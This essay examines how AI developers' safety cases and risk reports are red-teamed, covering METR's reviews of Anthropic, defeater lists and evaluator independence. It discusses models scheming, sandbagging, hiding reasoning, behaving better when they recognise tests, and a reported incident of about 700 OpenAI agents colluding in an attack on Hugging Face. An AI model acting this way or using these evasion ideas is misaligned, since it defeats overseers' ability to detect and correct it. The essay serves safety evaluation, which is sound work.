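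Two months later, however, Google used the same argument to interpret a worrying result. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) reports that outside testers found a "substantial propensity for strategic deception" in certain limited circumstances. Google concluded that this was "very unlikely" to cause severe harm because the model was not capable enough at stealth and situational awareness. It had solved one of four stealth challenges and three of eleven situational awareness challenges. Google still called the approach exploratory and did not tie it to any explicit criteria for accepting risk. But once a developer uses an argument to reassure people about a released model, reviewers can fairly ask whether the argument is strong enough to justify that reassurance.

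No AI developer meets the standards of aviation and nuclear power. The reviewers say the gaps reflect the state of the field and are not unique to DeepMind. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* reports that, as of March 2026, none of the published work it lists on alignment safety cases had gone through formal peer review. Failing an aviation standard means that the safety case cannot give the level of confidence that aviation demands. It does not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous, and the reviewers don't claim that it was.

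DeepMind does not appear to have published a reply, but Google's April 2026 framework addresses some of the same concerns. When a model reaches the threshold for stealth and situational awareness, Google may now consider the model's inclinations and the defences around it, as well as its abilities. The assessment also covers high-risk uses inside the company. The framework came out ten days before the review's date, so it was not a response to the published version.

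Researchers have also begun to measure those inclinations. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports that Gemini models misbehaved in about 2–3% of simulated scenarios, and in up to 8% when the automated auditor acted as a red team. The models typically behaved more safely when they recognized a test, so they may misbehave more often in real use.

### Safety cases with a public list of open defeaters

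In August 2026, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues tried to reuse DeepMind's argument in a second study led by Barrett, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. They imagined a company, RobotCorp, that makes robots for shared workspaces. Its chief executive wants a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software.

DeepMind's safety case was of little use to RobotCorp. The company could buy the model but not Google's oversight, on which the argument depended. It also wanted to keep any losses below $10 million, a hundredth of the threshold for severe harm in the earlier review. Barrett and colleagues concluded that DeepMind's inability argument was really a control argument, because it worked only if people monitored the model effectively. They added that genuine inability arguments will probably stop working for the most capable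 models.

The team restricted the agent to product development and added safeguards. It also replaced the decision to deploy the agent with a less risky one, whether to invest in further controls and evidence. It then published a table of 18 defeaters for the new safety case, with the status and severity of each. These four give an idea of the range:

| Defeater | Status | Severity |
|---|---|---|
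| Oversight designed for people may not work for AI | Superseded by stricter controls | Low |
| The agent may act faster than overseers can respond | Unresolved | High |
| Nobody has justified the target of a 1 in 10,000 risk | Open | Moderate |
| Using the agent may change how employees behave in unforeseeable ways | Open | High |

The team had fully dealt with only the first of these four defeaters and none of the other 14. Barrett and colleagues warn that an open defeater means only that the safety case needs more evidence or argument at that point, not that it will fail. They think more evidence would not settle the last one in the table, so RobotCorp would have to decide whether it could accept the risk. A manager who saw only the finished argument might not realize there was anything to decide. The example is fictional, though, and Barrett and colleagues never had to defend such a list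 to a customer or a regulator.

A list like this is useful only if people can still understand the entries after those who wrote them have moved to other work. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) drew on 46 papers to identify 16 things that a record of a defeater should cover. Their standard card records who or what found the defeater, which part of the system it affects, why it matters and what risk remains after any fix. It also keeps rejected objections and the conditions for reopening the question.

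The software company's card for the maintenance jobs might record that the agent gained a second route to live systems in May, that this contradicts claim 2, and that nobody has tested how much harm the agent could do through that route. After testing this, the company could mark the defeater as resolved, on condition that someone reopens it if the agent's permissions change again. Gohar and colleagues have demonstrated the cards in two case studies but have not yet tested whether they help the people who use them.

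### Defeaters written by AI

Four person-months is a long time for a developer that releases a new model every few months. Language models can write defeaters much faster, but someone still has to decide which ones are good. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) examined 171 defeaters that an earlier study had generated for two industrial safety cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and the other for a system that protects the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN.

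Each defeater was supposed to include a flaw, its location in the safety case and the reason it mattered. For instance, one flaw was that the collider's safety case relied entirely on a single monitoring system to detect a dangerous loss of beam. Two safety experts scored each of the three parts from 0 to 2.

The experts often disagreed. Rohlinger and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two people agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 if they always agree, and it was never higher than 0.44. The experts gave 42 of 75 defeaters the same score on why the flaws in the cruise control case mattered, but chance alone would have produced about 43 matches because both experts gave mostly top marks.

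Rohlinger and colleagues then trained an automated grader on defeaters that the experts had scored alike. Its average F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, was 0.84. Experts presumably agree most often about easy cases, so this score probably overstates the grader's accuracy on defeaters in general. The grader also learned to imitate the experts' scores for how specific and reasonable a defeater is, and a specific, reasonable defeater may still be wrong or too minor to affect the top claim.

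AI could therefore save a review team much of the work of finding possible objections, but not yet the work of judging them. The team might have a model propose defeaters for every step and spend its own time on the claims the safety case most depends on. Current models can probably write better defeaters than the models in this study, which date from 2024. But a developer that uses its own model for this faces the same problem as with AI red-teamers. A scheming model would have a motive to write 50 sensible objections and leave out the one that would refute the safety case.

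## What reviewers found in developers' risk reports

Barrett and colleagues judged DeepMind's safety case mostly from what the company had published. A reviewer who can question the developer and read unpublished evidence can also check the facts behind an argument. METR has had varying degrees of this access in a series of reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, beginning with a pilot in October 2025.

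### The pilot report

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Bowman, Wagner and colleagues concluded that the risk of sabotage by the company's models was very low but not negligible. They defined sabotage as misaligned actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. They focused on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's most capable model when they began writing. They avoided the term "safety case" because they were not trying to show that the risk was below a limit set in advance.

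They relied on three general claims:

- Opus 4 is unreliable at complex tasks that take more than tens of minutes.
- It cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks.
- It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay the same from one conversation to the next.

They did not think these claims were enough, so they also assessed nine specific routes to harm, such as sabotaging safety research or tampering with the training data of future models.

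Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger wrote an internal review for Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, and METR wrote an independent one. Both teams saw non-public evidence and accepted Anthropic's risk estimate, but doubted parts of the argument and the evidence. Bowman and colleagues largely agreed with the reviews, though they did not endorse every concern and thought more discussion could have settled some disagreements.

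METR accepted Anthropic's assessment of all nine routes and the claim about complex tasks, and mostly agreed with the other two general claims. Its main disagreement was about hidden reasoning. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 could hide a bad motive only if it worked out how to do so without writing anything down, which seemed beyond its abilities. METR thought a model might instead hide a motive instinctively or learn to in training, without needing a written plan. Opus 4 might also recognise a test without writing that it had, which would make its good behaviour in Anthropic's alignment tests weaker evidence than the company thought. METR still considered this unlikely, given experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities.

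METR also objected that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or poisoning training data. The difficulty depends on the company's precautions, and without any, existing models might conceivably succeed at either.

Some of METR's smaller objections were to individual pieces of evidence, including auditors' success at finding planted flaws. Users could easily trick Opus 4 into breaking its rules, and Anthropic had taken this as a sign that the model could not carry out complex plans. METR thought the two were barely related. Anthropic had also argued that a scheming model would gain little by pretending to be less capable, because the company would then give it less work and fewer opportunities for sabotage. METR answered that such a model might prefer to hide its abilities and wait for a better opportunity.

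### Ten assumptions for the developer to confirm

No test of the finished model could have told METR everything it needed to know about how Anthropic had trained it. Early in the review, METR therefore sent Anthropic a list of ten assumptions on which its own assessment was likely to depend. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each one and briefly explain its answer. METR calls this list an assurance checklist, and had used a similar one when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5. The assumptions included these:

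- Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce certain dangerous abilities.
- Nobody had seen the model sandbag at any stage of training, and monitoring that should have detected this had been running.
- Training had not penalised the model for writing about scheming or deception in its reasoning.
- METR's access was good enough to get roughly the best performance that Anthropic had seen from the model.

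METR could not publish the answers, but it asked Anthropic to let employees read them, which would give anyone who spotted an error a chance to object.

METR then asked for more detail on five subjects, including how accurate Anthropic's monitors were, what the company had done about a "deceptive AI" persona in early versions of the model, and whether any employee had blown the whistle over the risk report. Another was how Anthropic had calculated the growth in effective compute, a measure of training scale that takes better methods into account. Anthropic had used this growth to help rule out a dramatic jump in ability between Opus 4 and an earlier model. Anthropic explained its method, but METR could not directly verify the figures.

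METR asked Anthropic about training pressure on the model's written reasoning. Anthropic had first indicated that this pressure was negligible. When it investigated further to answer METR, it found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and it revised parts of the risk report.

The correction matters because a model penalised for what it writes may learn to hide bad intent, and its innocent-looking reasoning is then weak evidence of its intentions. Tests of the finished model would probably not have exposed the error, and Anthropic might not have looked again if METR had accepted its first answer.

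Bowman and colleagues say that the exercise led the company to change its training to make models' reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor. But the problem remains. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes from the August 2026 report that Anthropic had exposed models' reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot".

METR also tried to compare the checklist answers with what employees believed. Anthropic openly asked for volunteers who knew the subject, and METR could contact these and other employees privately. METR wanted to interview people who had not seen the company's answers, but it had interviewed only one by the time it published the review, and had noticed no substantial inconsistency.

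One interview is a very weak check. If one of the answers was wrong and one in five of the relevant employees knew it, a single interview would have a 20% chance of reaching someone who knew, and ten would have an 89% chance.

### Fewer objections after revision

METR received the first draft of Anthropic's report on 20 August 2025 and the last on 26 October. An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones. The drop from 23 to 12 is not an exact count of the problems Anthropic fixed, because some of the 12 were new and METR had raised others only in conversation or separate messages.

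A developer can get rid of an objection by finding better evidence or just by deleting the weak passage, but neither makes the model safer. Reviews may do more good when they lead the developer to change something other than the report, as when Anthropic changed its training.

In the spring of 2026, METR also began to publish its first reactions. For each of two reports, it released one review of the version it originally received and another of the revised version, so readers can see what was wrong with Anthropic's first argument even after the company has repaired it. METR (2026) recommends the review of the original.

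### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the argument

METR continued the series with four reviews in 2026. The table separates METR's view of each conclusion from its view of Anthropic's case for it.

| Review | Anthropic's claim | Is the conclusion right? | Is the case for it good enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Catastrophic risk from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 is very low but not negligible | Yes | Several supporting claims are weak |
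| May | Risk from Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research is very low | Yes | No |
| October | Risk from misalignment in the models of July 2026 is low | Probably | Not for confidently ruling out misalignment |
| November | Risk from automated research by the same models is low | Yes | It understates how much AI was speeding up research |

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) was based on an unredacted report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, METR's own tests, and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions.

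Anthropic claimed that its alignment assessment had found no evidence of dangerous, coherent goals in Opus 4.6, and METR agreed. Anthropic also claimed that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment. METR marked its position on this claim as "uncertain", which makes the lack of evidence much less reassuring. The model might have recognised that the test scenarios were artificial. The assessment had also missed some misbehaviour that was found in other ways. None of it was severe, but METR thought the assessment might have missed something worse.

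METR's other major objection was that Anthropic had little evidence about the limits of what Opus 4.6 could do on its own. The company relied mainly on a small survey of employees and made few predictions that a test could prove wrong.

METR also found a missing premise in the report's discussion of future models. The argument that Claude would not sabotage research at other AI companies would be much weaker if one of those companies used Claude widely and had poorer safeguards. METR wanted Anthropic to list "no such customer exists" as an assumption the argument depends on, so that someone would reopen the argument if it became false.

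Private answers from Anthropic led METR to drop one objection and downgrade another. In those answers, Anthropic also disclosed methodological problems with its tests of whether Opus 4.6 could complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. The model was probably worse at this than Anthropic had reported, which was slightly reassuring, but the disclosure made METR slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered errors in the company's other experiments.

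METR judged the argument more harshly in May, in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The review covers the part of the February risk report on AI systems that could take over research and development. METR used unpublished material from Anthropic, including some it had received for its previous review.

Anthropic again cited a survey of how its employees used the model. METR (2026) objected to the small sample, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options, and noted that METR had found it hard to get well-calibrated answers to similar surveys in its own research. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. Small samples leave a lot of room for error even when everyone agrees. If 15 employees all said no when asked whether a model could do a certain job, the rule for a run of failed attacks would still allow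 for up to 18% of similar employees saying yes.

Anthropic's argument also left out the important possibility that AI might greatly speed up research before it could do all the work itself. A survey showing that a model cannot replace a researcher does not rule this out.

METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the original report. It agreed because of other evidence that Opus 4.6 was not capable enough, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated a key field.

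A rough calculation shows how a reviewer can reach both verdicts. Suppose the reviewer starts with a 10% estimate that a model is dangerous, and a harmless model would produce the developer's survey result 1.5 times as often as a dangerous one. The survey lowers the estimate to about 7%. Suppose a harmless model would also be 20 times as likely as a dangerous one to pass the reviewer's own tests and show nothing alarming in public use. If this evidence is independent of the survey, the estimate falls to about 0.4%. Without the survey it would have been about 0.6%, so the reviewer's agreement with the developer depends little on the developer's argument.

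This way of reaching agreement is least useful before a release, when the developer has to decide without any record of public use. METR wrote in March that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been public for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new abilities. Even so, a few weeks without major incidents do not rule out a model that is scheming but waiting to act.

### The August report

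Anthropic's next risk report was 186 pages long. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its own estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It had also become less sure of its estimate for automated research, because its models had become too capable for its best task-based tests.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed that section for METR in October. They described their review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited abilities and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were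 not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

They saw less evidence than METR had in March, so some of their doubts might have disappeared if they could have questioned Anthropic. But examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

If the risk is low mainly because the models' abilities are limited, the conclusion will stop holding as the models improve. It then depends mostly on Claim 1 of the report, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The first limitation Anthropic lists in its analysis is that these capabilities may be stronger than it believes. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. This review may help catch mistakes, but a Claude model is a poor judge of whether Claude models are hiding something.

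METR had much more information in November, when it reviewed the section on automated research. Besides the private version of the report, it had extensive unpublished data from Anthropic, gathered for a wider assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought that most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. In May, it had criticised Anthropic for overlooking this kind of partial speed-up.

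METR still agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, even though it thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These judgements are compatible because an early warning threshold is meant to be crossed while the risk is still low. A developer that considers only whether the risk is low may notice the warning too late. On 10 November, five days after METR's review, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones.

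METR became more critical of Anthropic's arguments between 2025 and 2026, but this doesn't show that the arguments steadily got worse, because the reviews covered different claims and METR's access varied. One plausible reason for the change is that developers can no longer rely as much on their models' limited capabilities. In 2025 METR could set aside its worries about hidden motives partly because Opus 4 was not very capable. As models become more capable, developers increasingly need good evidence about the models' goals or the safeguards around them.

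### Reviews of other developers

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta do not appear to have had a comparable series of public reviews. METR has assessed OpenAI's models, but mostly by gathering its own evidence. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes its pre-release evaluation and risk assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. For Google DeepMind, the closest equivalent is the critique by Barrett and colleagues, who had less access to the company than METR had to Anthropic. No outside review of a Meta risk report or safety case appears to be public.

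All three companies did take part, along with Anthropic, in a pilot that began in February 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk that AI agents used inside the companies would start operating outside the companies' control. METR had planned this kind of assessment the previous autumn. It wanted to examine each developer as a whole because a review of a single model may miss risks that depend on how the company uses its models. It also planned to combine the results into a picture of the industry.

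This lets METR assess a company that has not written an argument for anyone to attack. But it does not replace a red team for a safety case, since a company can get a favorable assessment even if no one has tested the reasoning behind its own decisions.

### Checking claims or producing evidence

Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing in a personal capacity, wants outside teams to do more of this independent investigation. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she argues that talk of verifying developers' claims is premature because verification requires a precise claim and an agreed way to test it. Companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague for that, and researchers have no settled methods for measuring the risk. She adds that no company has published a set of claims that covers all the important questions.

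METR's reviews partly support this view. In March it complained that Anthropic had never specified how much misaligned behaviour, or what kind, would count as evidence of dangerous goals. Without such a standard, a reviewer can say the evidence is weak but has no clear way to show the claim is false.

Cotra would have outside teams work more like scientists, forming hypotheses about the risk, finding ways to test them and publishing as much of the evidence as possible. Readers would still have to trust that the investigators were not lying, but would not have to trust their judgement on difficult questions. She expects three benefits:

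- Companies could copy each other's safety methods. Legal and social obstacles make it hard for them to share details privately, and what they publish now often lacks the practical detail that others would need.
- Scientists outside the companies could take part in setting safety standards. They would suffer from a catastrophe too, but have less to gain than the companies' employees from moving fast.
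- Readers could judge the evaluators themselves, which would make it harder for a company to hire friendly ones.

Her example is METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating with each other and about 700 of them had joined the attack. A team that only checked the steps of a safety case might never have asked about this. METR published a description of its methods, but not its prompts or code, and Cotra believes a careful reader can interpret the incident about as well as she can.

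She also accepts, with good reason, that verification is valuable. Some claims are precise enough to check, such as whether Anthropic penalised its model for certain kinds of reasoning, or whether an employee answered a survey question. METR found problems with both by examining Anthropic's claims. In the first case, checking the claim also produced new evidence, so verification and gathering new evidence overlap.

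Companies' promises also need checking. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling the company's plan to embed outside evaluators among its staff "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments", meaning promises by AI companies to slow down. A company might publish excellent evidence about its models and still break such a promise, and its rivals would have little reason to keep theirs if nobody could detect the breach.

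A written argument also puts the burden of proof on the developer. If outside teams had to discover the risks themselves, a company could treat their failure to find any as permission to continue. Cotra instead says that companies should produce and publish much more evidence of their own. A reviewer could use that evidence to attack the developer's argument, and other researchers could check whether the reviewer had been fair.

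METR's November assessment shows how hard it is to do what Cotra asks. METR had wide access and produced much evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR considered most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to weigh it. Cotra would most want readers to form their own view of this kind of evidence, but they had to rely on METR's judgement.

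## Whether the red team is independent of those it tests

Anthropic redacted so much of METR's November assessment that readers had to trust METR's account of the evidence. Whether that trust is justified depends partly on how much influence Anthropic had over METR. A developer can influence a red team through the information it supplies, its managers, its money, and its control over access and publication. A team can be free of one kind of influence but exposed to another. METR, for example, takes no payment from Anthropic but needs the company's permission to study its unreleased models.

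### What independence protects and what it costs

A red team that learns about a system only from the blue team inherits the blue team's mistakes. If the software company's red team had asked how the agent reaches live systems, the blue team would have described the review process and left out the maintenance jobs, because its audit was out of date. The red team therefore has to check what it hears against the live system. But if it refused the blue team's information altogether, it would spend weeks rediscovering things that a scheming model might already know. Information can also leak to the blue team, which can then prepare for the attacks it knows are coming and look stronger than it is.

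Managers can pressure a red team without giving it orders. If the head of the agent project also decides the red team's promotions, the team may describe a serious flaw as a minor one. A company can avoid this by having the team report to someone outside the project. But a more distant team may never learn the unwritten things that people who work closely with the project pick up, such as which reviewers approve changes without reading them.

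An outside firm doesn't report to anyone at the developer, but it may want another contract. A team funded by someone else doesn't have that incentive to please the developer, though it may have fewer people and so less time to learn the system.

A developer that controls access can choose which model the team sees and for how long, and can end the arrangement after a bad result. A team can test a public product without the developer's permission, but it then can't see the training data, the internal monitoring or the models the developer uses only internally.

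Control over publication matters most when readers don't know how many reviews took place. Suppose a system has a serious flaw, and each of five red teams has an independent 50% chance of finding it. If the developer can block bad reports, it has a 97% chance of having at least one clean report to publish. A reader who sees only that report will think the system passed a fair test. A developer that gives up this control may tell the red team less, because it can no longer be sure its secrets will stay out of the report.

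A less independent team can still be the better choice if it knows much more about the system. In the earlier calculation, reviewers began with a 20% chance that a system had a dangerous flaw, and a clean report from a red team that would find the flaw 95% of the time lowered this to 1.2%. Suppose the team depends on the developer and would keep quiet about one in five of the flaws it found. It would then report the flaw only 76% of the time, and a clean report would leave a 5.7% chance that the system had the flaw. A fully independent team that knew the system less well, and would find the flaw only 60% of the time, would leave a 9.1% chance. However, outsiders cannot measure how often a team keeps quiet.

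### Mock attacks on nuclear sites

Nuclear sites test their guards with mock attacks, and investigators have examined some cases in which the two sides were not properly separate. In one exercise, on 26 June 2003, guards at Y-12, a nuclear weapons plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, defeated all four mock attacks. Computer simulations had predicted that they would lose at least two, which made the US Energy Department's site manager suspicious. In January 2004 the department's inspector general reported that two of the guards had seen the simulations of all four attacks shortly beforehand, and concluded that the results were tainted and unreliable.

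Current and former guards also told investigators about cheating that went back to the mid-1980s. They said guards had sometimes known the target in advance, managers had swapped weaker guards for stronger ones before a test, and some guards had tampered with the equipment that recorded hits. These accounts rest on memory, so they are weaker evidence than the finding about the 2003 exercise.

A red team's result can be worthless if the defenders have seen its plans, even if the attackers are skilled and honest. At Y-12, the prediction gave the site manager a reason to investigate. AI developers could easily make such a prediction by having someone outside the blue team write down, before a control evaluation, how many attacks they expect the safeguards to stop. If the safeguards stop many more than predicted, they may be good, but the developer would also have a reason to check for leaks.

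The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in September 2003 that commercial nuclear power plants had used extra guards or barriers during mock attacks, and that the attackers had no training in how terrorists operate. The industry then set up a professional team of attackers, and its trade association chose the security company Wackenhut to manage the team. GAO told a House subcommittee in September 2004 that Wackenhut also supplied the guards at about half of the plants the team would test. GAO thought this raised questions about the team's independence.

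Wackenhut had also supplied the guards at Y-12 in 2003, although the alleged cheating there began long before the company took over the contract. GAO pointed out a conflict of interest but did not report that the new attackers had gone easy on anyone.

The arrangement may even have made the exercises harder for the guards, because people who have guarded a nuclear plant know how its defences work, and the new team had training that earlier attackers lacked. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses the plants, barred team members from attacking the plant where they normally worked, and its own staff oversaw the exercises. This removed the temptation to spare close colleagues, but the company still had an interest in seeing its guards do well at all the other plants.

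A consultancy that designs safeguards for AI developers and also attacks them would have the same conflict. It could keep the two groups of staff apart, as the nuclear industry did with individual plants, but its managers would still lose business if the attackers embarrassed the designers.

### Assigned critics and people who really disagree

Even a red team with no conflict of interest may have little influence, because everyone knows it has been told to argue its case. Psychologists have compared such assigned critics, or devil's advocates, with people who sincerely hold the minority view.

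In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001), Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers tested three kinds of devil's advocate. Some were known to agree with the position they had to argue, some were known to disagree with it, and the rest did not reveal their view. Sincere dissenters led other people to find more and better solutions than any of the three did. Being assigned to dissent seemed to weaken the effect, even when the advocate believed the argument. In another experiment published that year, Nemeth and colleagues found that a devil's advocate could prompt people to think of more reasons for the view they already held.

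Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey (2002) reached a similar result with 201 employees and managers working in groups of three. Groups tend to look for information that supports the option they already prefer, and real disagreement within the group reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did.

These experiments measured how criticism affected the people who heard it. They did not test whether sincere critics are better at finding flaws, which is a technical red team's job. An assigned attacker who gets a harmful change past the reviewers has shown that the review process can fail, and the blue team can't dismiss this because the attacker was only playing a part.

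The results apply more directly to a red team that attacks a safety case. Its objections are judgements, and the developer may discount them if it thinks the team would have objected to anything. Barrett and colleagues set out to show that Google DeepMind's system was unsafe, so a developer could discount their review for this reason. A developer could lower the risk by including someone who already doubts the safety case. That person might also search harder, because someone who believes a flaw exists has more reason to keep looking after a week without finding one. The experiments provide no evidence on whether this happens.

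### METR's terms at Anthropic

METR first evaluated GPT-4 and Claude in 2023 under a non-disclosure agreement, with no right to tell outsiders what it found. Its position is much stronger now, but Anthropic could still have vetoed METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment argument, published on 20 October 2026, or redacted any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues disclose this at the top of the review. They made minor changes after hearing from Anthropic, but say that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they did not change any of their conclusions during the publication process.

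A veto can influence reviewers even if the developer never uses it, because they may soften their criticism to make sure the review is published. There is little sign of that here, since the published review was so critical. Its publication is good evidence that Anthropic will tolerate harsh criticism of its reasoning, but weaker evidence about what Anthropic would have done if the reviewers had concluded that the models were dangerous.

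Those reviewers had agreed their terms before Anthropic announced employee-like access for METR on 15 October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic has given six METR employees desks in its offices and company equipment. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) says they can publish their conclusions without risking a veto, but EconoTimes notes that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

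Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's assessment of 5 November. In return, METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether a finding depended heavily on redacted material. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

Anthropic's stated reason for redacting non-public material, that it could help competitors, is plausible. But nearly everything a reviewer learns inside a company is non-public, so the right to redact it covers almost all of the reviewer's evidence. Under these terms, Anthropic could remove the reasons for METR's verdict, though it could not change the verdict itself.

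Anthropic redacted nothing from the review over which it had a veto, but a great deal from the assessment for which METR had much better access. The number of redactions is a poor measure of independence, because a reviewer who spends weeks inside the company has far more confidential information to reveal than one who sees only a single document.

Secrecy also limits how well METR can check its own work. METR (2026) sorts sensitive information into six levels, from public to siloed within the organization. These rules protect developers' secrets, and METR would probably get less access without them. But they may also prevent some of the colleagues best able to spot a mistake from seeing the evidence.

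### OpenAI's terms for outside assessors

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organizations on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

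Apollo's terms allow OpenAI to ask for redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how redactions affect its conclusions. The limit is clearer than in Anthropic's case, where the company may redact any non-public information. It could still be hard to enforce, since an unfavourable finding will often rest on confidential evidence and OpenAI can give confidentiality as its reason.

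| | METR's review of 20 October | METR's assessment of 5 November | Apollo's assessment at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Anthropic's internal risk report | Internal data and staff, over eleven weeks | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and staff, over four months |
| Developer's power over publication | Veto, or redaction of any part | Redaction of non-public information | Redaction of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
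| What the developer removed | Nothing | Most of the evidence that METR found most informative | Apollo has not yet reported |

Another of Apollo's terms bars it from publishing what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule keeps rumours and misunderstandings out of the reports, but it also makes interviews less useful for checking whether employees' beliefs match the company's official answers, which is how METR used them in its 2025 review. If an employee contradicts OpenAI and no document settles the matter, Apollo can say little more than that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

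OpenAI also controls much of what the assessors will study. METR can set its own priorities, but the first phase covers only OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make the models safer, but outsiders should not count it as an independent check on OpenAI.

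Red teams still need some inside access. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*, Apollo Research (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught problems like the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on procedures around the model. For example, the company's monitors may not cover every place it uses the model, and even a fully independent outsider can't check this with access only to the public product.

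### Who pays

Under Anthropic's standard for independence, evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic also wants them to have expertise in frontier models, including how evaluations can go wrong.

METR meets the financial part of this standard better than most. *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations. Its funding comes mainly from donors, including The Audacious Project, The Pew Charitable Trusts and Schmidt Sciences, and it has a small contract with the European AI Office. It doesn't accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies or donations made at their direction. It also promises to disclose any conflict of interest that it can't remove.

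METR does use large amounts of free tokens, the units in which companies sell use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used Anthropic's tokens mostly to analyse data for the November assessment. Working inside Anthropic also requires equipment and office space, which Anthropic provides. Employee-like access therefore makes METR more dependent on Anthropic operationally, even though neither pays the other.

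Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), by contrast, argues that evaluators should be fairly paid, as they are in larger, older industries. Paid firms can hire more people, and a developer that needs a safety evaluation should arguably bear the cost. But a firm that depends on these fees has a reason not to upset its clients.

Anthropic has chosen to pay another of its evaluators, the consulting company Accenture. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will test models and their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announces that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation. It also acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc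 reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026).

Losing Anthropic's work would hardly hurt Accenture as a whole. Even if Accenture received all of Anthropic's $1 billion, that would be $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of its 2025 revenue of roughly $70 billion. But the people who do the evaluations could lose their jobs if the work ended. Accenture also helps businesses and governments use AI, so it benefits when they trust the products.

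Pooled funding would make an evaluator's income depend less on its verdicts. If several developers paid into a fund and someone else chose the evaluators, an evaluator could criticise one developer without losing its income. The developers would still share an interest in lenient evaluators, so it would matter who ran the fund.

### Gyges's case against METR

In a September essay, published before the October announcement, Gyges argued that METR could not be a meaningful check on Anthropic. Gyges was responding to Anthropic's chief executive, who had compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks.

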